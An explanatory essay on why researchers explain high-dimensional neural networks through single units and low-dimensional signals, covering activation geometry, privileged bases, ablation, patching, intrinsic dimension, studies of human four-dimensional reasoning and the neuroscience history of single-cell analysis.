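# Why high-dimensional neural networks are explained in low-dimensional terms, and what those explanations lose

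## What makes a neural network high-dimensional, and what is a low-dimensional explanation?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The millions or billions of weights that govern these computations are set by training rather than by hand, so a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide one by studying the lists of numbers, each of which has thousands of entries in a current language model.

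Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the length of these lists has shaped the explanations people give. People find it hard to reason about spaces with many dimensions, where intuitions formed in two or three mislead them, and this pushes them towards "the familiarity and comfort of low-dimensional signals". A single unit provides such a signal, so people treat the properties of single units as if they described what the whole network does. Leavitt and Morcos add that this assumes the unit is typical of the others and is responsible for some well-defined part of the network's behaviour.

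The claim is partly about researchers' motives and partly about networks. Researchers might study single units because they are comfortable to think about or for excellent technical reasons, and they could be right or wrong about the units in either case. Leavitt and Morcos support their claim about motive with an argument and an analogy, not a study of researchers. The two assumptions about units can be tested experimentally, but explaining the tests requires defining some terms first.

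### From two units to ten thousand

A unit, or neuron, is one number that a network computes on the way from input to output. In the simplest kind of layer, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many language models use a gated version. In this version, the unit computes two different weighted sums, passes one through φ and multiplies the result by the other (Kim, 2026, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*). Either way, each unit produces one number for each input, which in a language model is a token (a word or piece of a word).

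Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B. An input that gives A the value 3 and B the value 1 can be plotted as the point (3, 1) in a plane. The pair (3, 1) is the layer's activation vector for that input, and the plane is its activation space. A second input might land at (1, 3) and a third at (2, 2). Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, similarly treats the firing rate of one recorded brain cell as a point on a line, the rates of two cells as a point in a plane, and the rates of *n* cells as a point in a space of *n* dimensions.

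The arithmetic stays the same as units are added. Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model, has 10,240 units in each layer of this kind, so every token becomes a point with 10,240 coordinates. Distances and angles between such points still have exact formulas, but we can no longer draw the points.

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. Weights of 1 and 1 give A + B, which is 4 for all three inputs above. Weights of 1 and −1 give A − B, which is 2, −2 and 0. Geometrically, computing each value amounts to dropping a perpendicular from the point onto a line. The neuroscience paper *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes a linear readout of brain activity as a projection along a direction. Weights of 1 and 0 give A itself, so a single unit is also a direction, with only one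 non-zero weight.

Directions can also be added together to make an activation vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a curve or the mention of a famous person.

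### Which axes matter

A basis is a set of axes that gives every point exactly one list of coordinates. In the two-unit layer, the A and B axes form a basis, and so do the axes for A + B and A − B, which lie at 45 degrees to them. Switching between these bases changes the coordinates without moving the points, and geometry alone gives no reason to prefer either basis.

The nonlinearity does single out one set of axes. Suppose a point's weighted sums, before the ReLU, are 3 and −1. The ReLU acts on each unit separately and moves the point to (3, 0). Measured along the tilted axes, the original point has coordinates 1.41 and 2.83. Both are positive, so a ReLU acting on those axes would not move the point. The result depends on which axes the ReLU acts on, and the architecture determines those axes. A set of axes that the architecture makes special in this way is called a privileged basis.

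Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the effect to computer memory. A processor's operations act on bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, a nonlinearity that acts on individual units may encourage a network to keep one feature in each unit. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) isolated the nonlinearity's role by using functions built to favour axes that seldom coincide with the ordinary ones, each of which corresponds to a single unit. The activations lined up with the axes the functions favoured, which rules out the ordinary axes themselves as the cause.

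Other lists of numbers inside a network have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists that represent words as they enter a model. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before, but the coordinates are entirely different. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the seventeenth coordinate means, though it can still make sense to ask about a direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". They also caution that a privileged basis is necessary for asking whether a unit has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it has one.

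In a transformer, the design behind current language models, only some of the values a layer computes have a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the values just after the nonlinearity as having one, but not the layer's output, which a further matrix has mixed. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, should also lack a privileged basis.

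In trained models, the axes of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates took extreme values somewhere in a test batch, whereas arbitrary axes should have spread such values out. Yet the model's performance did not depend on these special axes. Randomly rotating the whole network had almost no effect on it, and networks with rotations built in from the start trained just as well. The researchers provisionally attribute the special axes to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A coordinate can therefore stand out for reasons that have little to do with what the network computes.

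### Ablation and patching

Watching a unit shows which inputs go with high values. Researchers find out whether the network depends on the unit by changing its value and seeing what happens to the output.

Ablation replaces a unit's value with zero or with its average over some set of inputs. In the three-input example, A has an average of 2, so zero ablation of A moves the point (3, 1) to (0, 1) and mean ablation moves it to (2, 1). Arora and colleagues note that zero ablation is simpler but can produce activations unlike any the network normally has, so a drop in performance may be due as much to the unusual activations as to the loss of the unit. Ablation can also be applied to directions. Deleting the A − B part of (3, 1) leaves (2, 2), which changes both units.

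Patching replaces a value in one run of a network with a value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for newcomers, gives an example with three runs of a language model. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation vector at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference in this context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

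This patch copies thousands of numbers at once, so it identifies a layer and a token but not which units or directions inside the vector caused the effect. Patching a single unit or direction can test this.

### Three things called dimension

The literature uses the word "dimension" for at least three quantities, which Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish. The ambient dimension is the number of units, or more generally the number of coordinates in each data point. The embedding dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that together hold most of the variance in the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives this number by finding the directions along which the data vary most. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape that the data form, even when that shape is curved.

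A circle shows how far apart the three can be. Put it in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with centre c and radius r, lying in the plane of two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1:

point(θ) = c + r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

If u and v have non-zero weights on every unit, the activations of all 4,096 units rise and fall as the angle θ goes around the circle. The ambient dimension is the number of units, 4,096. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, half the variance lies along u and half along v, so the embedding dimension is 2. The angle alone determines a point's position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

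Adding (r/2) cos 2θ along a third perpendicular direction bends the circle out of its plane. One angle still locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. The embedding dimension now depends on how much of the variance counts as "most". The first two directions hold eight ninths of the variance, or about 89%, so the embedding dimension is still 2 at a threshold of 80%, which Jazayeri and Ostojic describe as common, but rises to 3 at 95%.

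Real networks show the same sensitivity. Kim counted principal directions in 58 language models using a different criterion, based on the cosine of the angle between each activation vector and its reconstruction. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and the count is the number of directions needed for the average cosine to reach a set value. For Qwen2.5-3B, reaching 0.99 took 61.3% as many directions as there are units, and reaching 0.97 took 42.9%. In one early layer of that model, a single direction satisfied the variance criterion, yet keeping a tenth of the directions gave a cosine of only 0.73. Variance counts squared distances, so one direction with very large variation can dominate the total, while the cosine ignores length. Kim calls this PCA count "intrinsic dimensionality", a name that most other work reserves for the count on a curved shape, so two papers can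 report very different intrinsic dimensions for similar models without disagreeing.

Estimates of the curved kind of dimension are far lower. The widely used TwoNN method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. For points scattered evenly along a line, the second distance is typically twice the first. The typical ratio is about 1.41 on a surface, about 1.04 in twenty dimensions, and 2 to the power 1/*d* in *d* dimensions, so *d* can be calculated from the ratio. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used this and related methods, and reports intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10 in five language models with 4,096 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) reports roughly 5 to 37 across 28 models with 768 to 4,096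 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, or 1 to 3% of the available coordinates.

Cheng and colleagues explain that noise distorts the estimate when the neighbours are very close, and curvature distorts it when they are far away. They and Joshi and colleagues measured only the vector at the last token of each text, whereas Kim measured the units inside the layers across running text, so curvature may not account for the whole gap between 61% and 3%. Even twenty coordinates are far too many to draw.

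### Four ways to cut the numbers down

A low-dimensional explanation describes a network with one or a few numbers instead of the full list. Some reduction seems unavoidable, though how to do it is an open choice. Olah argues that people understand a computer's memory, which is also a high-dimensional space, only because they can split it into variables and reason about each separately, and that activations need to be split in the same way.

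An explanation by a single unit keeps how that unit's value changes from input to input and discards what every other unit is doing. An explanation by one direction keeps a weighted sum over the whole layer but discards all differences at right angles to that direction, just as A + B is 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). A small circuit, which is a few units and the influences between them, keeps a chain of causes for one task and discards the contribution of the rest of the network. A flat plot keeps the positions of many inputs along two directions, usually the top two from PCA, and discards their distances along all the others, so points far apart in activation space can land on the same spot. Such a plot would preserve the flat circle, but it would discard a ninth of the bent circle's variance and show no sign of the bend.

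## Why do people's intuitions fail in high-dimensional spaces?

People learn about space in two and three dimensions, and they apply the same intuitions to plots of activations. They assume that the middle of a cloud of points is typical and that two lines at 84 degrees are almost unrelated. Both assumptions lead to mistakes in thousands of dimensions. Leavitt and Morcos open their paper with an example of this kind of mistake, involving the Gaussian distribution.

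### The empty middle

In one dimension, the standard Gaussian is the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A random point in *d* dimensions has *d* coordinates, each drawn independently from that curve. The probability density, or probability per unit of volume, is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where *r* is the distance from the origin, so it is highest at the origin for every *d*. In two dimensions, a graph of the density looks like a hill, and anyone who pictures that hill would expect most points to land near the summit.

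In high dimensions they land far away, because there is very little room near the summit. The volume of a thin shell at distance *r* grows in proportion to r^(d−1), so the chance of landing at distance *r* is proportional to

r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2)

For a point drawn from a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, the probability density of its distance *r* from the origin is proportional to *r*^(*d*−1) · e^(−*r*²/2). The first factor accounts for how much volume there is at that distance, and the second for the Gaussian's density there. With *d* = 1 the first factor is always 1, so the most likely distance is 0. In general the most likely distance is √(*d*−1), which is 1.41 for *d* = 3 and 99.995 for *d* = 10,000. In the last case, the Gaussian's density at that distance is lower than at the origin by a factor of about 10^2171, but the increase in volume more than offsets this.

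The lengths also vary surprisingly little relative to their average, as Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a point is the sum of its *d* squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has an average of *d* and a variance of 2*d*. For *d* = 10,000, the squared length is about 10,000, give or take 141, so the length is about 100, give or take 0.7. In three dimensions, the spread is nearly the same, 0.67, but the average length is only 1.6, so some points lie close to the origin and others more than twice as far out as the average. In 10,000 dimensions, a point at half the average length almost never occurs.

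Leavitt and Morcos compare the high-dimensional Gaussian to a soap bubble. The comparison corrects the belief that most samples fall near the center. But because a bubble has only air in the middle, it may also lead readers to think that the Gaussian's density is low at the center, where it is actually highest.

*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains the same effect to psychologists, who often record many variables for each person. It plots how far 2,000 points from a 40-dimensional Gaussian are from the mean, and none of them is close. People in a data set like that may be alike only in being about equally far from average. Mean ablation could have a similar problem. Setting one unit out of thousands to its average hardly moves the activation vector, but setting a whole layer to its average moves the vector to the mean, which may be far from any real activation.

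The crowding towards the outside doesn't depend on the bell curve. Shrinking the radius of a solid ball in d dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99^d, so the outermost 1% of the radius contains 1 − 0.99^d of the volume. That is 3% in three dimensions, 63% in a hundred and over 99.99% in a thousand.

If a cube in d dimensions runs from −1 to 1 along every axis, the centre of each face is always at distance 1 from the middle, but the corners are at distance √d, which is about 1.7 in three dimensions and 100 in ten thousand. Wegner draws the high-dimensional cube in three ways: as an ordinary box, as a shape with spikes for corners, and as a box with its volume near the surface. Each drawing shows a different effect, but Wegner warns that all three are drawings of a two-dimensional cube.

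The growth of volume also makes a high-dimensional space impossible to search exhaustively. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show that if sample points are 0.01 apart, a line of length 1 needs 100 of them and a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 10 billion. Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality. A layer with 10,240 units has too many combinations to test even with only two values per unit, so researchers see how a network behaves on only a tiny part of its activation space.

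### Almost everything is nearly perpendicular

Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0. If you pick a direction at random and write it as a vector of length 1, its cosine with the first axis is its first coordinate. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

The root-mean-square cosine similarity between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Two such directions are within three degrees of perpendicular about 5% of the time in three dimensions and more than 99.9% of the time in 4,096.

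Intuitions about angles can mislead researchers who explain networks by directions. Suppose a researcher compares two directions in a layer of 4,096 units and finds a cosine of 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. That cosine is more than six times the typical size for random directions, even though the two lines would look unrelated if drawn on paper. A random pair would have a cosine that large less than once in a billion tries. Finding two directions almost exactly perpendicular is only weak evidence that training separated them, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too.

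A high-dimensional space also has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but *Super-Gaussian directions of random vectors* (2015) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with *d*. To see why, suppose we choose *N* directions at random and count a pair as nearly perpendicular if the absolute value of its cosine is at most ε. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives how much of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its "waist", the region nearly perpendicular to a given direction. The share outside the waist shrinks roughly as e^(−dε²/2), so that is roughly the chance that a given pair fails. There are about N²/2 pairs, so if *N* is below about e^(dε²/4), the expected number of failures is less than one, and at least one choice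 of *N* directions must have no failures.

With *d* = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of axes. Raising ε to 0.2 increases that to about 6 × 10^17. In three-dimensional space, any four directions include at least one pair with a cosine of a third or more, again ignoring sign. A network can use the extra directions in a high-dimensional space to store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

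Distances between points become similar for the same reason. Two Gaussian points each lie about √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras they are about √(2d) apart. Wegner simulated 100 random points at a time. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the distances divided by their average.

| Dimensions | Average length | Average distance between two points | Relative spread of the distances |
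|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 81% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 4.41 | 24% |
| 100 | 10.10 | 14.05 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 31.61 | 44.65 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100.03 | 141.50 | 0.7% |

On a plane, some points are close together and others are far apart, but in 10,000 dimensions every point is about equally far from every other. Wegner remarks that methods based on nearest neighbours or cosines then lose their effectiveness.

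These calculations assume that points vary equally and independently along every axis, but activations in trained networks don't. If they did, then in a sample of a million activations in 4,096 dimensions, the second nearest neighbour of a point would typically be only about 0.2% farther away than the nearest. The neighbour-based estimates of roughly 5 to 37 intrinsic dimensions in language models imply much larger gaps, so the nearest neighbour of an activation vector can still be informative.

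The effects are weaker in this case, but they don't disappear. If points varied equally along only 20 perpendicular directions, the cosine between two points, measured from the centre of the cloud, would typically be about 0.22 in size. That is much larger than 0.016 but still well below the 0.58 of ordinary space. The figure of one in a billion holds only for directions picked at random. Two directions learned from the same activations may both lie mostly in the same small part of the space, which would make a cosine of 0.1 between them less surprising.

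### Learning to get around in four dimensions

The mathematics shows that low-dimensional pictures mislead, but it is little help in working out what people can learn. Psychologists have studied this learning mostly in four dimensions, because a computer can still display a four-dimensional scene the way a photograph displays a three-dimensional one.

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, gave five adults a maze program to use at home. Each four-dimensional maze was a single corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the researchers' names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. Red and blue tints helped show how far away things were in those two directions. At the end of the corridor, the player had to turn to face the starting point,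 which the bends hid from view, and the program showed the error in degrees. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

Players could only move forwards or backwards. To follow a bend in the hot direction, they had to rotate until the new stretch lay straight ahead. This rotation changed the direction of every earlier stretch relative to the player, so players could not treat the maze as an ordinary one with a separate temperature reading.

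Most players practised for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. One player started with an average error of 97 degrees, no better than chance. The error fell quickly over the first 20 mazes, then stayed around 46 degrees until about the 140th, when it began to fall again. Over the last ten mazes it averaged 16 degrees, about the same as the player's final error in three-dimensional mazes.

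Aflalo and Graziano showed that an error of 46 degrees in four dimensions need not indicate any grasp of the fourth dimension. They simulated a player who had none and pointed to the start of the second stretch of corridor instead of the first, so took account of only three of the four stretches. This strategy gives an average error of 28 degrees with perfect three-dimensional skill, and 38 degrees with the human player's three-dimensional accuracy. Four of the five people ended well below 28 degrees, averaging between 8 and 17 over their last ten mazes, after spending between 98 and 323 minutes in the four-dimensional mazes. The fifth was still at 28 degrees after about 160 mazes and then stopped.

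Participants clearly learned something, but it is harder to say exactly what. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) review this experiment and later ones in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*. They report an objection from the psychologist R. F. Wang that people can solve the pointing task by algebra. For instance, a player might keep four running totals and update them by rule at every turn, without any impression of a four-dimensional space. Earlier work ruled out even fewer alternative strategies. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab reports that observers in its four-dimensional environments easily learned landmarks and followed paths, which a person might do from memory without using geometry.

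Later researchers tried tasks that would be harder to solve indirectly. In *Human four-dimensional spatial intuition in virtual reality*, Ambinder, Wang, Crowell and colleagues (2009) showed four adults successive slices of a four-dimensional tetrahedron and asked them to judge the distance between two corners or the orientation of a surface. Ogmen and colleagues report that the true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, although participants received no feedback. Wang later pointed out that length is a one-dimensional property and orientation a two-dimensional one, whatever space the object is in, and so asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their estimates also rose with the true values. Wang and A. U. Frank then argued over whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation.

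In another experiment in the review, Miwa and colleagues let 12 people explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, for up to three hours. Eight could then navigate between checkpoints with at least 70% success. In a second test, people saw several views of a cube with coloured sides and had to work out, for example, which colour was opposite green. Seven of 12 reached 70% on the four-dimensional version.

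*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen, Ogmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can see that a moving hypercube is keeping its shape. Six students, one of them an author of the paper, watched pairs of moving objects in a virtual reality headset and chose the rigid one. The researchers excluded one student who performed close to chance. The other five did about as well with hypercubes as with cubes. The researchers call this ability "3 1/2 D perception" because they found no evidence of a complete experience of four dimensions.

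With five participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. In a second experiment, reaction times for cubes and hypercubes did differ significantly. Performance did not clearly improve between sessions, and the researchers suggest that participants may have been using visual abilities they already had.

Most participants in these experiments could get right answers about four-dimensional objects, some after only a few hours, so people are probably not simply limited to three dimensions. It is still unclear whether they did it by visualizing the objects, by calculating or by some mixture of the two, and why a sizeable minority failed.

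### How many variables people can combine

Spatial tasks may not be the best guide to work on neural networks, where a researcher usually wants to know how several quantities jointly produce an output. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested people on a closer match, statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, fertiliser might help a plant only if the plant gets enough water. In a three-way interaction, that dependence would itself change with a third variable, such as light. Halford and colleagues chose these problems because people can't solve them by considering the variables one at a time.

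Halford, then at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues gave thirty academics incomplete descriptions of interactions along with sets of bar graphs. The participants had to complete the descriptions to match the graphs (University of Queensland, 2005). They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and one said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On a five-way interaction, they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues conclude that four variables is about the limit of what people can process.

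Four is far fewer than 10,240 units, but the number of dimensions is not the same as the number of interacting variables. For example, the sum of a thousand unit values is a function on a thousand-dimensional space. Its variables don't interact, because each unit's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other 999.

A ReLU does create interactions, since a small change in one input has an effect only if the weighted sum is above zero. But a person can work out what that input does from just two numbers, its contribution and the total of the rest. Five units whose effects all depended on one another would probably be harder to think about than a thousand whose effects add up. The finding is therefore a reason to look for explanations with few interacting parts, which could be units, directions or summaries of whole layers.

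### From four dimensions to thousands

Leavitt and Morcos use the Gaussian example to support their claim that people struggle with high-dimensional spaces. The mathematics is correct. The claim about people is plausible, but these experiments don't test it, because none of them measured where people expect the points of a high-dimensional Gaussian to lie. Authors who teach the subject regularly describe the answer as counterintuitive, which is some evidence for the claim.

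The four-dimensional experiments are less relevant to this claim than they seem, because the effects that mislead people hardly exist in four dimensions. The outer 1% of a four-dimensional ball's radius contains only 3.9% of its volume, and the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 0.5. A person could master the maze without ever encountering a space in which most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. People's success in the maze is therefore poor evidence that practice would correct wrong intuitions about 4,096 dimensions, and failure would not have shown that those intuitions are impossible to correct.

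Larger studies stop at four dimensions as well. *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021) comes closest to testing experts. Mathematically educated people and others handled hypercubes in virtual reality, and the larger of its two studies had 70 participants. Akdoğan and Alaçam (2025) gave 101 students of architecture, engineering and social sciences a mental rotation task with cubes of two, three and four dimensions. None of these studies used anything like an activation space, which has no walls or objects to look at. Its axes represent computed quantities rather than places.

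Mathematicians can't picture 10,000 dimensions either, but they can prove correct results about them by adding up *d* identical terms. Wegner's proof that lengths concentrate near √d takes a few lines and works for every *d*, and Wegner taught the material to final-year undergraduates. Whether someone who follows the proof but can't picture the result has understood it is a separate question. An interpretability researcher can also rely on calculation, by comparing a measured cosine with 1/√d before deciding whether it is large. The danger is greatest when a picture seems so obvious that nobody does the calculation, so Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to keep using their intuitions but check them at each step.

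There is less evidence that difficulty with high-dimensional spaces leads people to explain networks in terms of single units. None of these experiments measured whether people who find such spaces harder also rely more on single units. Someone could test this fairly easily by giving interpretability researchers a short quiz on high-dimensional geometry and comparing their scores with the methods they use. Leavitt and Morcos wrote about familiarity and comfort in their paper, but in a 2021 tutorial they wrote instead about the "tractability" of low-dimensional signals. The change matters because tractability can be a good scientific reason to focus on those signals.

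Even if the difficulty drives researchers towards low-dimensional signals, it doesn't explain why they would choose individual units. Like the value of unit A, the value of A + B reduces 4,096 dimensions to a single number for each input, and it is just as easy to plot, rank or average.

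## Why did researchers choose single units as the thing to explain?

Researchers chose units over other directions partly because neuroscientists had spent decades describing brains one cell at a time before anyone studied a large artificial network.

### One cell at a time

In the late nineteenth century, anatomists disagreed about whether the nervous system consists of separate cells or forms one continuous mesh. The first view, known as the neuron doctrine, won. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) explains that the doctrine became a focus of experiments in the 1950s, when new techniques let researchers record from inside single cells. The name also came to cover the stronger claim that the properties of cells explain behaviour and thought.

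Recordings soon turned up cells with surprisingly specific responses. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues announced that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls that their audience was electrical engineers, who were coming to see "feature extraction" as a necessary first step in recognizing patterns. The idea of a feature-detecting cell was therefore part of engineering as well as biology almost from the start. Barlow and Keffer Hartline had both worked on the same cells, and at first neither believed much of what Lettvin's group reported.

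In the same period, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges or bars at particular angles. Results like these led neuroscientists to routinely look for a cell's receptive field, meaning the feature of the sensory world that activates it, and to take that feature as defining the cell's function. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) credits this search with a huge growth in knowledge of how the brain is organized, including the discovery that cells in several regions are arranged in columns.

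Horace Barlow turned the practice into five principles, or "dogmas", in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*. Information Philosopher's web profile *Horace Barlow* reproduces them. According to one, describing how a nerve cell influences other cells and responds to their influence is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". According to another, perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word describes. Researchers work as if this latter dogma were true of artificial networks when they look at the images that most activate a unit and give it a one-word name.

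Barlow's dogmas are about how cells influence one another, which is closer to describing a circuit than to labelling a single unit. He did not claim that a cell makes sense in isolation. The vision scientist David Marr objected that even a full account of the influences between cells leaves out what the system is computing.

The single-cell approach was harder to apply in brain areas that combine many kinds of information, where Vaccari and colleagues report that cells tend to respond to mixtures of variables. They add that many earlier studies had presented the rare cells with one clear preference as representative. Some of those cells may have looked selective only because the experiment tested too few variables. As researchers became able to record from many cells at once, they shifted their attention to whole populations. Convenience also affected which cells researchers studied. Parker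 notes that they often concentrate on large, tractable cells instead of the smaller and often more numerous interneurons.

The available instruments clearly had a lot to do with this history. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* describes the stain that first made individual neurons visible, and later the recordings from inside cells, as techniques that may have shaped the field's basic assumptions. But in artificial networks, a program can save the values of thousands of units as easily as the value of one, so machine learning researchers didn't need to study units separately just to get the data.

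### From cells to units

Leavitt and Morcos trace one part of the habit, measuring a unit's selectivity, directly to neuroscience. Selectivity is how much a unit's response differs between kinds of input. The simplest method is also similar in both fields. Neuroscientists show an animal many images and note which ones make a cell fire most, and machine learning researchers run a data set through a network and pick out the images that give a unit its highest values.

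Feature visualization goes further by generating an image that strongly activates the unit. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's value, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) credits the core idea to Erhan and colleagues' 2009 work. It also shows how a single image can mislead. The image generated for one unit in a vision network had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of images, checked against real photographs, showed that it mostly responds to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

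Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this kind of inspection with a score. They assembled a large set of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, to show where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the areas of the images where its value was in its top 0.5%. The unit's score for a concept is the area shared by these marked areas and the concept's labelled areas, divided by the total area the two cover together. They counted a unit as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

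That threshold is low, since a highlighted area and a labelled area of the same size need to overlap by only about 8% to meet it. Bau and colleagues therefore asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people had already found understandable descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those units, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

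The best-known single unit in a language model also dates from 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' values, and found that one of the units that contributed most tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value also made the model write positive or negative reviews, respectively, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

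Their classifier was well suited to finding a unit like this. It was trained with a penalty on the total absolute size of its weights, and that penalty is ten times larger for reading a feature spread evenly over 100 units than for reading the same feature from one unit. The penalty could not have created the sentiment unit, which is accurate on its own, but it made such a unit easier to notice than an equally informative direction spread over many units. The comparison also doesn't show how well the other 4,095 units would have done without the sentiment unit.

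By 2020, researchers were openly borrowing from neuroscience. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the Circuits project, describing it as "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". They proposed studying individual neurons, and even individual weights, as closely as biologists study cells. To show that certain units in the vision network InceptionV1 detect curves, they used several classic methods from visual neuroscience, such as rotating an image and watching one unit's response fade as that of the unit tuned to the next angle grows. They also used methods that are hard to apply to a brain. They worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set new weights by hand to follow the same procedure. The resulting units behaved much like the originals.

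Olah and colleagues define features as directions, but say that talking about individual units is often most helpful. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection could matter in 25 ways, which a researcher can't consider separately.

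### Why activations have to be split up

Researchers took methods and a vocabulary from neuroscience, but they might also have had good reasons of their own to break networks into small parts. Olah gave one in the 2022 note on variables and interpretable bases.

A network is a function that assigns an output to every possible input. One way to understand a function is to check its output for one input at a time, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody could examine more than a negligible share of them. Olah argues that even realistic inputs vary in an enormous number of ways. A photograph, for example, could show any object from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying tiny networks, or by explaining what a network does close to one particular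 input, but neither method explains a large network as a whole.

Programmers face just as many possible inputs when they work out what an unfamiliar program does. They can succeed because the code is a finite description of how the program handles every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, even if there are hundreds of billions of them.

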